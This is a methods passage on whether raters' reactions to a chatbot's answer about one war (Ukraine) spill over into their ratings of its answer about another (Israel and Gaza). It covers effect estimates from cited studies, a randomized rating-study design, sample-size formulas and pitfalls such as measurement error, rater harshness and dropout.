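| Two answers from one named model, and raters agree with the first | 0 to 2 points higher (assumed) | A gain more than half as large as the loss from disagreement |
| Two answers from different named models, and raters disagree with the first | 0 to 3 points lower (assumed) | A drop more than half as large as with one model |

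### A gap without any spillover

Suppose raters hold the same combinations of views as the Weibo users who took a side on both wars. Support for the Palestinians was 9.6 points higher in the pro-Russian camp than in the pro-Ukrainian one. Assume also that raters accept an answer that leans their way 30 points more often than one that doesn't. The two camps' acceptance of an answer leaning towards the Palestinians will then differ by

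0.096 × 30 = 2.9 points,

even if nobody has read anything about Ukraine. If the answer leans towards Israel, the gap is the same size but pro-Ukrainian raters are the more favourable camp.

The assumed 30 points is close to the gap Stray and colleagues measured. Conservatives gave an average of 74 points to answers written from their side and 47 to answers from the other side, while liberals gave 75 and 48. Both gaps are 27 points, which would make the composition effect 2.6. These are scores rather than shares of people who accept an answer, and all 20 issues were domestic, so the figure for wars could well differ.

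The Weibo figure also depends on leaving out users who were neutral on Gaza. If we include them, 47.7% of the pro-Russian camp and 42.8% of the pro-Ukrainian camp in Tao and colleagues' data backed the Palestinians. The composition effect falls to about 1.5 points if we assume that these neutral users rate the answer as its opponents do.

In an American panel it would probably be larger and in the opposite direction. The earlier estimate from party differences suggests that Americans who want to cut aid to Ukraine are 20 points more likely than others to side with Israel. Assuming the same agreement effect, they would be 6 points more likely to accept an answer leaning towards Israel.

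Comparing only raters with the same view on Gaza should remove the gap, but a survey question never measures that view perfectly. If we assume the question's reliability is 0.7, adjusting for the answers removes only about 70% of the gap. The remaining 0.9 points would look like a small spillover from Ukraine.

Some people also distrust chatbots whatever the subject. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, a 2025 study of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, found that each step to the right on the political spectrum multiplied a user's odds of seeing bias in the chatbot by 1.32. Raters who start out suspicious may mark down both answers even if neither rating affects the other.

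### Being persuaded about Ukraine

If the first answer changes a rater's mind about Ukraine, her rating of the second answer should hardly change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a generous estimate of how far one exchange can move an opinion. At the end of the field experiment, some participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income. The conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

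Suppose an answer about Ukraine also moves opinion on that war by 0.36 standard deviations, and 6% of the change carries over to Israel, the top of Coppock and Green's interval. Opinion on Israel then moves by 0.36 × 0.06 = 0.022 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve with half the raters on each side, about 0.9% of raters switch sides. Each changes their approval by the assumed 30 points, so average approval changes by less than 0.3 points.

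Even if half the change carried over, the average would move by only about 2 points. The 0.36 figure is also probably too high for a war, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions on it. The prediction is least reliable for raters fully persuaded by the first answer, because large changes spread more readily than small ones in Keskintürk's model.

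Unlike a grudge, any such change should raise ratings of answers with one lean and lower ratings of answers with the other.

### Holding the first answer against the chatbot

The best reference for the size of a grudge is Bonomi's trade experiment, in which a speaker lost 13 to 20 points when readers disagreed with the speaker about abortion. Among supporters of abortion rights, the loss was 14.5 or 22.4 points, depending on which trade argument they read. Among opponents, it was about 12 points for either argument.

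But Bonomi measured support for a policy, not ratings of what the speaker said. Ratings could shift more, because the rater is judging the speaker's own words, or less, because she can dislike a chatbot and still admit it wrote a good answer. Bonomi's participants also read both stances in one short speech, so they had no time to forget the first.

Studies that did measure ratings suggest a smaller effect:

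- The 0.28 points of satisfaction that an agreeing chatbot lost by belonging to the other party, in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, are equivalent to 7 points out of 100.
- In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the stronger warning cost ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations in rated persuasiveness, or about 9 points if we assume a standard deviation of 30.
- In the main part of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against users' views on basic income whenever the subject fitted. Users rated the platform as more biased by about 3 points out of 100, and were 3 to 4 points less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it didn't detectably change.

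The third result is the closest to source spillover, because people judged the whole platform after it had taken a side on one issue. It probably understates the effect of a plainly one-sided answer, since 40% of those users never received a message that mentioned basic income. If only the other 60% reacted, their ratings of bias rose by about 5 points. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) similarly found that people rate a news story as less credible the further their politics are from the outlet's.

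The assumed drop of 7 points is in the middle of these figures. On the five-point scale, it means 28 out of 100 raters choose one step lower than they otherwise would.

The drop may occur mostly among people who would otherwise have liked the second answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the other party's label counted against the chatbot only when the chatbot agreed with the participant. Our rater already disagrees with the answer on Israel, so her rating of it may have little room to fall. Someone who wants to arm Ukraine but not Israel would be a better test case.

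Raters also have to notice which way the first answer leans. In Kim and colleagues' study, the chatbot openly took a position, yet only 1,456 of the 1,983 participants passed a check on whether they had understood it.

A composition effect can partly offset a grudge or add to it. Suppose a panel with the Weibo users' views first reads an answer that favours Ukraine, which lowers the model's approval by 7 points among pro-Russian raters and doesn't raise it among pro-Ukrainian ones. Pro-Russian raters' approval of the next answer will then be 7 − 2.9 = 4.1 points lower than pro-Ukrainian raters' if it leans towards the Palestinians, and 7 + 2.9 = 9.9 points lower if it leans towards Israel. A researcher who used only the pro-Palestinian answer would underestimate the grudge, and one who used only the pro-Israel answer would overestimate it. Averaging the two gaps gives the correct figure of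 7 points.

### Agreement earns less than disagreement costs

A rater who liked the answer on Ukraine will probably rate the next answer at most 2 points higher for that reason, because Bonomi found that agreement on abortion helped the speaker little or not at all.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar imbalance in people's trust in a chatbot. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Participants therefore trusted the agreeing chatbot no more than the balanced one, but trusted the opposing one nearly a full point less. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the chatbot agreed or disagreed about the subject under discussion, not an earlier one.

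If simple trust were the cause, the earlier formula would give a bonus of two thirds of the loss, or 4.7 points for an assumed loss of 7. Such a bonus would be evidence for simple trust and against Bonomi's explanation. It might also appear among people attached to a particular chatbot.

### When another model wrote the first answer

Most of the drop should disappear if raters believe a different model wrote the first answer. Separating the speakers removed the loss in Bonomi's follow-up, but the 95% interval for what remained runs from about −6 to 8 points, so up to about half of the original loss could have remained.

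More of the loss may carry over for AI systems. In the experiments on misbehaving assistants, between 39% and 63% of the damage to one AI's reputation carried over to AIs in general. With an assumed loss of 7 points, that would mean a drop of 2.7 to 4.4 points. A drop of 4.4 points would refute the prediction, and this is quite possible if people think of chatbots as interchangeable.

Leaving out the model's name should remove most of the effect only if raters stop believing that one system wrote both answers.

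### Two moral issues

Bonomi found no spillover from economic issues to moral ones, but this is weak evidence that firm moral views on Gaza would keep the first answer from affecting how people judge the second. In a comparison of 131 people who opposed the trade deal, adding an argument for it changed the share who took the speaker's side on abortion by −1.2 points (95% interval about −19 to 16). For opponents of the tax reform, the estimate was −3.6 points (−12 to 5). Neither result rules out a spillover as large as the 8 points that Bonomi found from transgender adoption to taxes.

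Because either war can provoke moral disagreement, raters are more likely to hold the AI system's first answer against it when they rate the second than they would be if the first answer were about a trade deal. The effect should be larger when the first answer is about the war the rater cares more about.

Questions asked before raters see the AI system's answers could also affect the results. An experiment in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) found that reminding people of ideological norms before asking about policies made their answers more ideologically consistent. If a rating study opens with questions about ideology, raters may bring their stated views on the two wars into line with their side's, which would increase the composition effect.

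### Balanced answers

Most of these effects should shrink if the answers are balanced. When Stray and colleagues gave people a short paragraph from each side, approval averaged 68 points among conservatives and 69 among liberals. Using that one-point difference as the agreement effect, together with the Weibo users' views, gives a composition effect of 0.1 points. Default answers fall in between. GPT's averaged 60 points among conservatives and 72 among liberals, and a 12-point agreement effect would give about 1.2.

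A balanced first answer also gives fewer raters a reason to resent the model. This effect could be especially large among Republicans, because Polarization Research Lab reports that asking models to be neutral reduced perceived left-wing slant most in that group.

However, balanced answers don't satisfy everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one from their own side. One participant complained that there are "not two sides" to school vouchers. People who see one country as the aggressor and the other as its victim may likewise object to an even-handed answer about a war, and think less of the model afterwards.

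### Raters who know little about one war

Ignorance should reduce spillover when it concerns the first war a rater is asked about and increase it when it concerns the second. Suppose she reads a chatbot's answer on Ukraine and then its answer on Gaza. If she knows little about Ukraine, she may not notice or mind that the first answer leans to one side, and then she has no reason to rate the second one lower because of it. If she has strong views on Ukraine but knows little about Gaza, she can't easily judge the second answer on its merits, so she may rely more on her opinion of the chatbot.

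The second half of this is uncertain. It fits Bonomi's trade experiment, where people knew much less about trade than about abortion. But the warnings about ChatGPT's bias had about the same negative effect among people who said they knew the topic well as among those who didn't.

### Other countries and longer gaps

Outside the United States, the composition effect could be positive or negative, and it should be close to zero where people's views on the two wars are unrelated. The assumed sizes of the grudge effect are less certain there, because they come mostly from American experiments, and American party labels may make people quicker to treat a chatbot as an opponent.

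Elsewhere, a model's nationality could matter more than its party. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) examines this in China, using foreign and domestic chatbots that correct misinformation about climate change. A Chinese rater who already expects an American model to favour Ukraine may not think less of the model for doing so. The same answer from a Chinese model could surprise the rater and lower their opinion of that model more.

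The time between the answers should matter everywhere. In a rating study they are minutes apart, but on Velez and colleagues' platform only 0.7% of conversations concerned the war in Iran. They paid participants to have ten conversations a week, and at that rate a user would discuss that war about once every 14 weeks. People who follow wars closely will ask more often, but many users will have forgotten what the chatbot said about one war by the time they ask about another.

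## How to test for spillover in a rating study

In a rating study, people can read a chatbot's answers on two wars within minutes of each other, when a grudge over one answer is most likely to affect how they rate the other. This effect is hard to distinguish from other things that produce the same ratings. Random assignment rules out most of them, but what the researcher asks and when also matter.

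### The procedure

Researchers should ask raters for their views on both wars before showing them any answers, because these views determine who counts as disagreeing with the first answer. If researchers ask only afterwards, the answer may already have persuaded some mild opponents, who would then count as agreeing with it. The remaining opponents would hold firmer views on average, which would make the spillover look larger than it is.

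Asking first has a drawback too. Blackwell et al. (2025) point out that a question about party can make people see whatever comes next in a more political light, and that some studies have found such effects lasting for weeks. One compromise is to ask about the wars in a separate survey a week or two earlier, among questions on other subjects. Questions about party can wait until the end, since one chatbot answer is very unlikely to change a person's party.

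Next, the researcher gives every group the same two versions of the AI's answers about Israel. Half the raters in each group read the version that favours military aid, and half read the version that opposes it. A grudge against the AI should lower ratings of both versions, while a change of opinion about Israel should lower ratings of only one.

Each version also needs several texts. Suppose the grudge averages 7 points out of 100 but varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 3. A study with a single text could easily find 4 or 10, however many raters it had. With ten texts, the standard error from this variation falls to 3 ÷ √10, or about 1 point. Stray and colleagues limited answers to about 150 words and removed bold type and other formatting, which would be sensible here too.

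Chance then decides what each rater reads before the answer on Israel:

| First answer | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| A subject unrelated to politics | The same assistant |
| Ukraine, for sending arms | The same assistant |
| Ukraine, against sending arms | The same assistant |
| Ukraine, for sending arms | A different assistant |
| Ukraine, against sending arms | A different assistant |

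The raters who read only about Israel are the single-answer control. The unrelated answer shows whether reading and rating any answer makes people harsher or more generous the next time. The last two groups show how much of any grudge is specific to the assistant that provoked it. Bonomi tested separate speakers with only one combination, a speaker against abortion rights and an argument for the trade deal, so it would be worth including both leans here.

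Equal numbers of raters should also read the answer for arming Ukraine and the answer against it. If everyone read the answer against, the raters who disagreed with it would all be supporters of arming Ukraine, and they might rate an answer about Israel differently from the control group even without spillover. With equal numbers, supporters and opponents of arming Ukraine each make up the same share of the disagreeing raters as of the control group.

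Researchers should also randomize the order of the wars, so that half the raters read about Israel before Ukraine and half read about Ukraine first. They can then check whether resentment over the Israel answer affects ratings of the Ukraine answer as much as the reverse. Each rater's first rating also serves as an extra control, because it can't depend on an answer she hasn't read yet.

Raters then judge the answer's slant, accuracy and acceptability in separate questions, in random order. A person might think an answer is accurate and still disapprove of it, and a grudge might affect one judgement more than another. But raters may not fully separate these judgements. Stray and colleagues asked seven questions about each answer, including whether it was fair and whether people would trust the AI, and the replies all correlated positively, most of them strongly. In *Expert Evaluation and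 the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI responses about mental health, even experts' ratings of a harm's severity and likelihood correlated at 0.91.

Separate questions about approval, fairness and accuracy are still useful, because people's answers to them can respond differently to the same change. When Stray and colleagues moved from one-sided answers to balanced ones, people's approval fell by up to 10% on average, but their agreement that the answer was fair fell by 2% at most. For accuracy, it would help to ask about a single sentence that the rater can judge on its own. If people who disliked the answer on Ukraine also doubt a true sentence about the size of the aid budget, their dislike has affected their judgment of accuracy as well as their approval.

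At the end, the researcher asks raters for their view on Israel again, then asks which side the first answer took and whether the same assistant wrote both answers. It is safer to analyse everyone first and then repeat the analysis with only the raters who got the last two questions right. Annoyed raters may remember the first answer better than contented ones, so dropping people from the start could create differences between the groups that random assignment was meant to prevent.

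### Hiding or naming the model

Stray and colleagues hid the models' names and introduced each answer with the words "Imagine that an AI gave the following response", so participants had no particular reason to think that one system had written all four answers. That suited a study of neutrality, but in a study of source spillover, raters need to know when they are reading the same system again.

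Labels can have large effects on ratings. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. They randomly assigned participants to read that all the comments came from a human, an AI, or a combination of the two, or to read nothing about their origin. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, comments with fallacies averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label.

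So a label may matter most when people find something to object to in the text. A spillover study that used only polished answers might miss a difference between assistants that appears when an answer is weak. But the experiment used comments on fairly neutral subjects such as digital rights, and people may find something to object to in any answer about a war.

If a study names a real system such as ChatGPT or Grok, what participants already think of that system can affect their ratings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, most people who were told nothing about bias did not yet have strong opinions about AI models' political leanings. But that was in the winter of 2025–26, and opinions may have changed since. A name could also still matter a great deal to the minority who did have strong opinions.

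Invented names are a reasonable compromise. Raters who are told that "Assistant A" wrote both answers can hold the first against it when judging the second, without knowing which company made it. They have less reason to do so if the second answer is credited to "Assistant B". A smaller group could read the same texts under real names to see how much reputation adds. Researchers have to correct false labels afterwards, as Nahar and colleagues did when they told participants at the end that people with AI assistance had written all the comments.

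A spillover study should have people rate one answer at a time on a scale. Head-to-head comparisons, like those in the slant project described by Polarization Research Lab, would miss a grudge that lowers people's ratings of both answers equally, because the difference between the answers would stay the same.

### Several answers from one person

Having each rater judge several answers saves money and shows how the same person responds to different subjects, but it also allows spillover. Researchers who only need to know how people judge an answer about Israel could avoid this by asking each rater about one war, though they would have to recruit more people.

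Survey research offers strong support for questioning people more than once. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) argued that measuring an opinion both before and after a message makes estimates much more precise without changing them. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a partial replication with 13,163 American adults, repeated six classic political science experiments in different designs and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

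A spillover study measures how the first thing people read affects their response to the second, an effect that is a nuisance in an ordinary experiment. It therefore makes sense to ask participants for their opinions on Israel twice. Having them rate the same answer twice is a poor idea, though, because they will remember their first rating and may repeat it.

The data that Stray and colleagues have released already allow a rough version of the test, for domestic issues. Participants had stated their positions, and the answers they saw were randomly chosen from eight types. About 930 of the 7,434 participants should have first seen an answer arguing for the opposite side, and about 930 others a balanced one. If the released file records the order in which people saw the answers, anyone can compare how the two groups rated their second answer. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, the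 comparison would probably detect a drop of about 4 points. Since participants didn't know whether the answers came from one system, a drop would mainly reflect resentment of AI in general.

### How many raters

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real and as large as they assume, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant at the 5% level. For a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂,

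raters per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

If 50% of the control group accept an answer and a grudge reduces this to 37%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.250 + 0.233) ÷ 0.13², or about 225. For a difference between two averages,

raters per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

The table uses both formulas, again assuming that approval has a standard deviation of 30 points.

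| Effect to detect | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| Share who accept the answer falls from 50% to 37% | 225 |
| Average approval falls by 7 points | 290 |
| Average approval falls by 3 points | 1,570 |
| Average approval rises by 2 points | 3,500 |
| Share who accept the answer rises from 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| Any average changes by 0.04 standard deviations | 9,800 |

A study can easily detect a large penalty for disagreeing with raters about another conflict, but a small reward for agreeing with them is hard to detect. Keeping all five possible marks in the analysis also helps, because detecting a 2-point rise takes almost three times as many raters if the analyst reduces the marks to "accepts" and "doesn't accept".

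Comparing the assistants takes more people than measuring the grudge alone. If the drop is 7 points with the same assistant and 3 with a different one, the study has to detect a difference of 4 points, which takes about 880 disagreeing raters for each assistant. Putting 880 people in each of the six groups in the design above provides enough of them whatever the balance of opinion. For example, if 70% favour arming Ukraine, 616 people disagree with the answer against it and 264 with the answer for it, for a total of 880. The whole study would need about 5,300 people with a view on Ukraine, fewer than Stray and colleagues recruited. It would need twice as many to estimate the grudge separately for each order of the wars.

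Dynamic constraint is much harder to test. Even on the generous assumptions used for the predictions, persuading people about Ukraine would change their opinion on Israel by only 0.022 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 32,000 raters per group. Measuring each rater's opinion both before and after greatly reduces the number needed. If the two measurements correlate at ρ, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, the 9,800 raters per group needed to detect an effect of 0.04 fall to about 3,500, and the 32,000 fall to about 12,000. Most studies still can't recruit that many, so a null result from a normal-sized study would be only weak evidence that opinions on the two wars are not connected in this way.

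### How an unrandomised analysis finds spillover that isn't there

Many evaluations will have only ratings and a survey of people's views, with no randomly assigned first answer. Whenever the survey measures views on Israel imperfectly, it is a mistake to predict ratings of the answer on Israel from views on both wars and count any remaining effect of views on Ukraine as spillover.

Let G be a rater's real view on Israel and Gaza and U her view on Ukraine. Both have a variance of 1, and they correlate at r. Her rating R depends only on G:

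R = b × G + noise.

There is no spillover in this example. The survey doesn't observe G, however. It records M, which is G plus random error and has reliability k. Since reliability is the real share of the variation, the variance of M is 1 ÷ k. The covariances, which show how much two quantities vary together, are

- b × r between R and U;
- b between R and M;
- r between M and U.

A regression of R on M and U gives U the coefficient

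[cov(R, U) × var(M) − cov(R, M) × cov(M, U)] ÷ [var(M) × var(U) − cov(M, U)²].

Putting in the values gives (b·r ÷ k − b·r) ÷ (1 ÷ k − r²), and multiplying the top and bottom by k gives

false coefficient = b·r(1 − k) ÷ (1 − k·r²).

With b = 0.5, r = 0.4 and k = 0.7, the false coefficient is 0.06 ÷ 0.888, or about 0.07. Views on Ukraine appear to affect the rating, even though it depended only on views on Israel. This happens because the survey misses part of each person's view on Israel, and their view on Ukraine helps predict the missing part. The false coefficient is zero if the survey measures views on Israel perfectly (k = 1) or if the two views are unrelated (r = 0).

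A correlation of 0.4 is higher than any we found for these two wars. With the 0.17 estimated from American party differences, the false coefficient is only 0.026. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 1, even so small a coefficient would have roughly a 70% chance of being statistically significant in a study with 7,434 raters. With a correlation of 0.4, the chance would be 80% with only 1,600 raters.

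*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) showed that more data makes the mistake more likely. In the paper's example, ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days and controlled for how hot people said it felt, a measure with a reliability of 0.4, instead of the actual temperature. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of simulations. In another case, with 30,000 observations, the false-positive rate was 25% even though the reliability was 0.8 and the correlations were only 0.2.

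Asking more questions reduces the problem. If three questions about Israel each have a reliability of 0.7 and unrelated errors, their average has a reliability of 0.875, and the false coefficient in the first example falls from 0.07 to 0.03. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate people's real views separately from the error in their survey answers. These models need good information about reliability, though, and a wrong figure leaves some of the false effect in place. Randomising the first answer avoids the problem, because it also balances the part of people's views that the survey misses.

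### Harsh raters

Some people give low marks to everything. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the three experts differed in a consistent direction. One scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On a question about boundaries, the stricter expert gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where the more generous one gave a 4.

Some raters are harsher than others, which makes it look as if disliking one answer leads people to dislike the next. Suppose raters' harshness has a standard deviation of 15 points, and everything else that affects a mark has a standard deviation of 26. The total standard deviation is then √(15² + 26²), or about 30. Harshness accounts for a quarter of the variance, so one person's marks for two answers correlate at 0.25. People who mark the answer on Ukraine 10 points below average will, on average, mark the answer on Israel about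 2.5 points below average, even without spillover.

A harsh rater is just as harsh on subjects unrelated to war, so everyone could first rate the same reference answer, for instance about how to store bread, and the analyst could adjust for that mark. In this example, the adjustment would reduce the number of raters needed by only 6%, so the reference answer is more useful for checking that the groups are equally harsh. The analyst should not subtract each person's average over the two war answers. If a grudge lowers the second mark by 7 points, it also lowers the average by 3.5, so subtracting the average would hide half of the effect.

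The more common remedy is a mixed model, which estimates a separate effect for each rater and each text. Nahar and colleagues used one for their 32 comments. Without rater effects, an analyst treats several marks from one person as marks from different people. If marks from the same person correlate at 0.25, four marks from each of 7,434 people, or 29,736 in total, give only about as much information about average approval as 17,000 marks from different people.

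Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much it matters in AI evaluation that the same people rate many items. They simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real ratings, some of them from 123 people who had all judged the same 350 conversations. The p-value for one comparison was 0.019 when they ignored that the same people had judged different conversations, and 0.045 when they accounted for it. In a set of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for who gave each rating increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

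Pandita and colleagues advise having more people judge each item than the usual three to five, though a spillover study would have hundreds anyway. Researchers can only model rater effects if each rating is linked to an anonymous rater ID, and Pandita and colleagues note that many datasets don't include these IDs.

### Party, shared lean and dropout

Raters' party can create a link between their views on Ukraine and their ratings of an answer on Israel without any spillover. That link would be just as strong among raters who read only about Israel, so comparing each group with this control removes it. Raters may also infer the assistant's party from its first answer. To separate this from disagreement about the war itself, the analyst can look at people whose view on Ukraine is unusual in their party. A Republican who wants to arm Ukraine might mark the assistant down for arguing against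 it, even though he thinks the assistant is Republican. Bonomi's checks with independents and non-partisan speakers would work for an assistant too.

The single-answer control also accounts for answers that lean the same way, because each of its raters sees only one answer. With existing ratings, the only option is to measure each answer's lean independently and compare answers with similar leans. This is much less reliable because answers can differ in many other ways.

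Dropout can make spillover look smaller than it is. Suppose 10% of the raters who disagree with the first answer quit before rating the second, and would have rated it 20 points lower than those who stay. The average among those who stay is 2 points too high, so a real drop of 7 points looks like 5. The warning sign is that more raters quit after an answer they disagree with than after the unrelated one.

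The consent form in Stray and colleagues' study promised people that they could leave at any time and that their partial data would not be used. As a result, researchers can't tell from the released data whether the people who left had just read something that annoyed them. A spillover study could keep the same promise and still count how many people left each group, if the consent form said so.

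If dropout does differ between groups, the researcher can calculate upper and lower limits for each group's true average. Suppose 90% of a group stay and give an average of 55. The true average is 49.5 if everyone who left would have given 0, and 59.5 if they would all have given 100. That 10-point range is wider than a grudge of 7 points, so preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Researchers can reduce dropout by keeping the survey short and asking for the mark on the second answer before any optional comments.

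### Who is on the panel

Random assignment gives a fair estimate of spillover among the people in the study, but whether that estimate holds for the public depends on who took part. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models without seeing their names, with separate recruitment quotas for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

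Participants chose their own topics, so politics would probably matter more in a study about wars. Another reason an age quota is important here is that young and old Americans differ far more over Gaza than over Ukraine. Quotas for party alone don't guarantee balance even on domestic issues. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main divide between liberals and conservatives. It would be better to recruit participants by their views on the two wars, using the earlier survey.

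Recruitment dates and payment can also affect the results. Stray and colleagues filled their quotas for liberals and moderates within a few days, then reopened the study to conservatives only and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00. Conservatives who joined for the higher payment may differ from those who joined earlier for less. They also answered on later dates, which matters little for the death penalty but could matter a great deal for a war if a ceasefire began in between. A study should recruit all sides over the same days and randomly assign each day's participants across all the groups. One group in Bonomi's main experiment started a few days late, and adjusting for the date made almost no difference, but that experiment was about trade deals, which rarely change in a week.

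Weighting can correct an unbalanced panel afterwards. Suppose people who care strongly about Ukraine mark the second answer down by 10 points and everyone else marks it down by 3, and that the first group makes up 50% of the panel but 30% of the public. The panel's average markdown is 6.5 points, but the weighted estimate for the public is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Each strongly concerned rater counts as 0.6 of a person and each other rater as 1.4, so 1,000 raters give about the same precision as 860 in a balanced panel.

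Weighting raters by their views on Ukraine and Israel requires a reliable figure for how many people in the public hold each combination of views. Petrova and colleagues could weight by age and ethnicity because the census records them, but it doesn't record views on wars. A researcher would need a good poll that includes these figures, and pollsters seldom publish them. Without such a poll, the best course may be to report spillover separately for each combination of views, so that others can apply the right weights when the figures exist.
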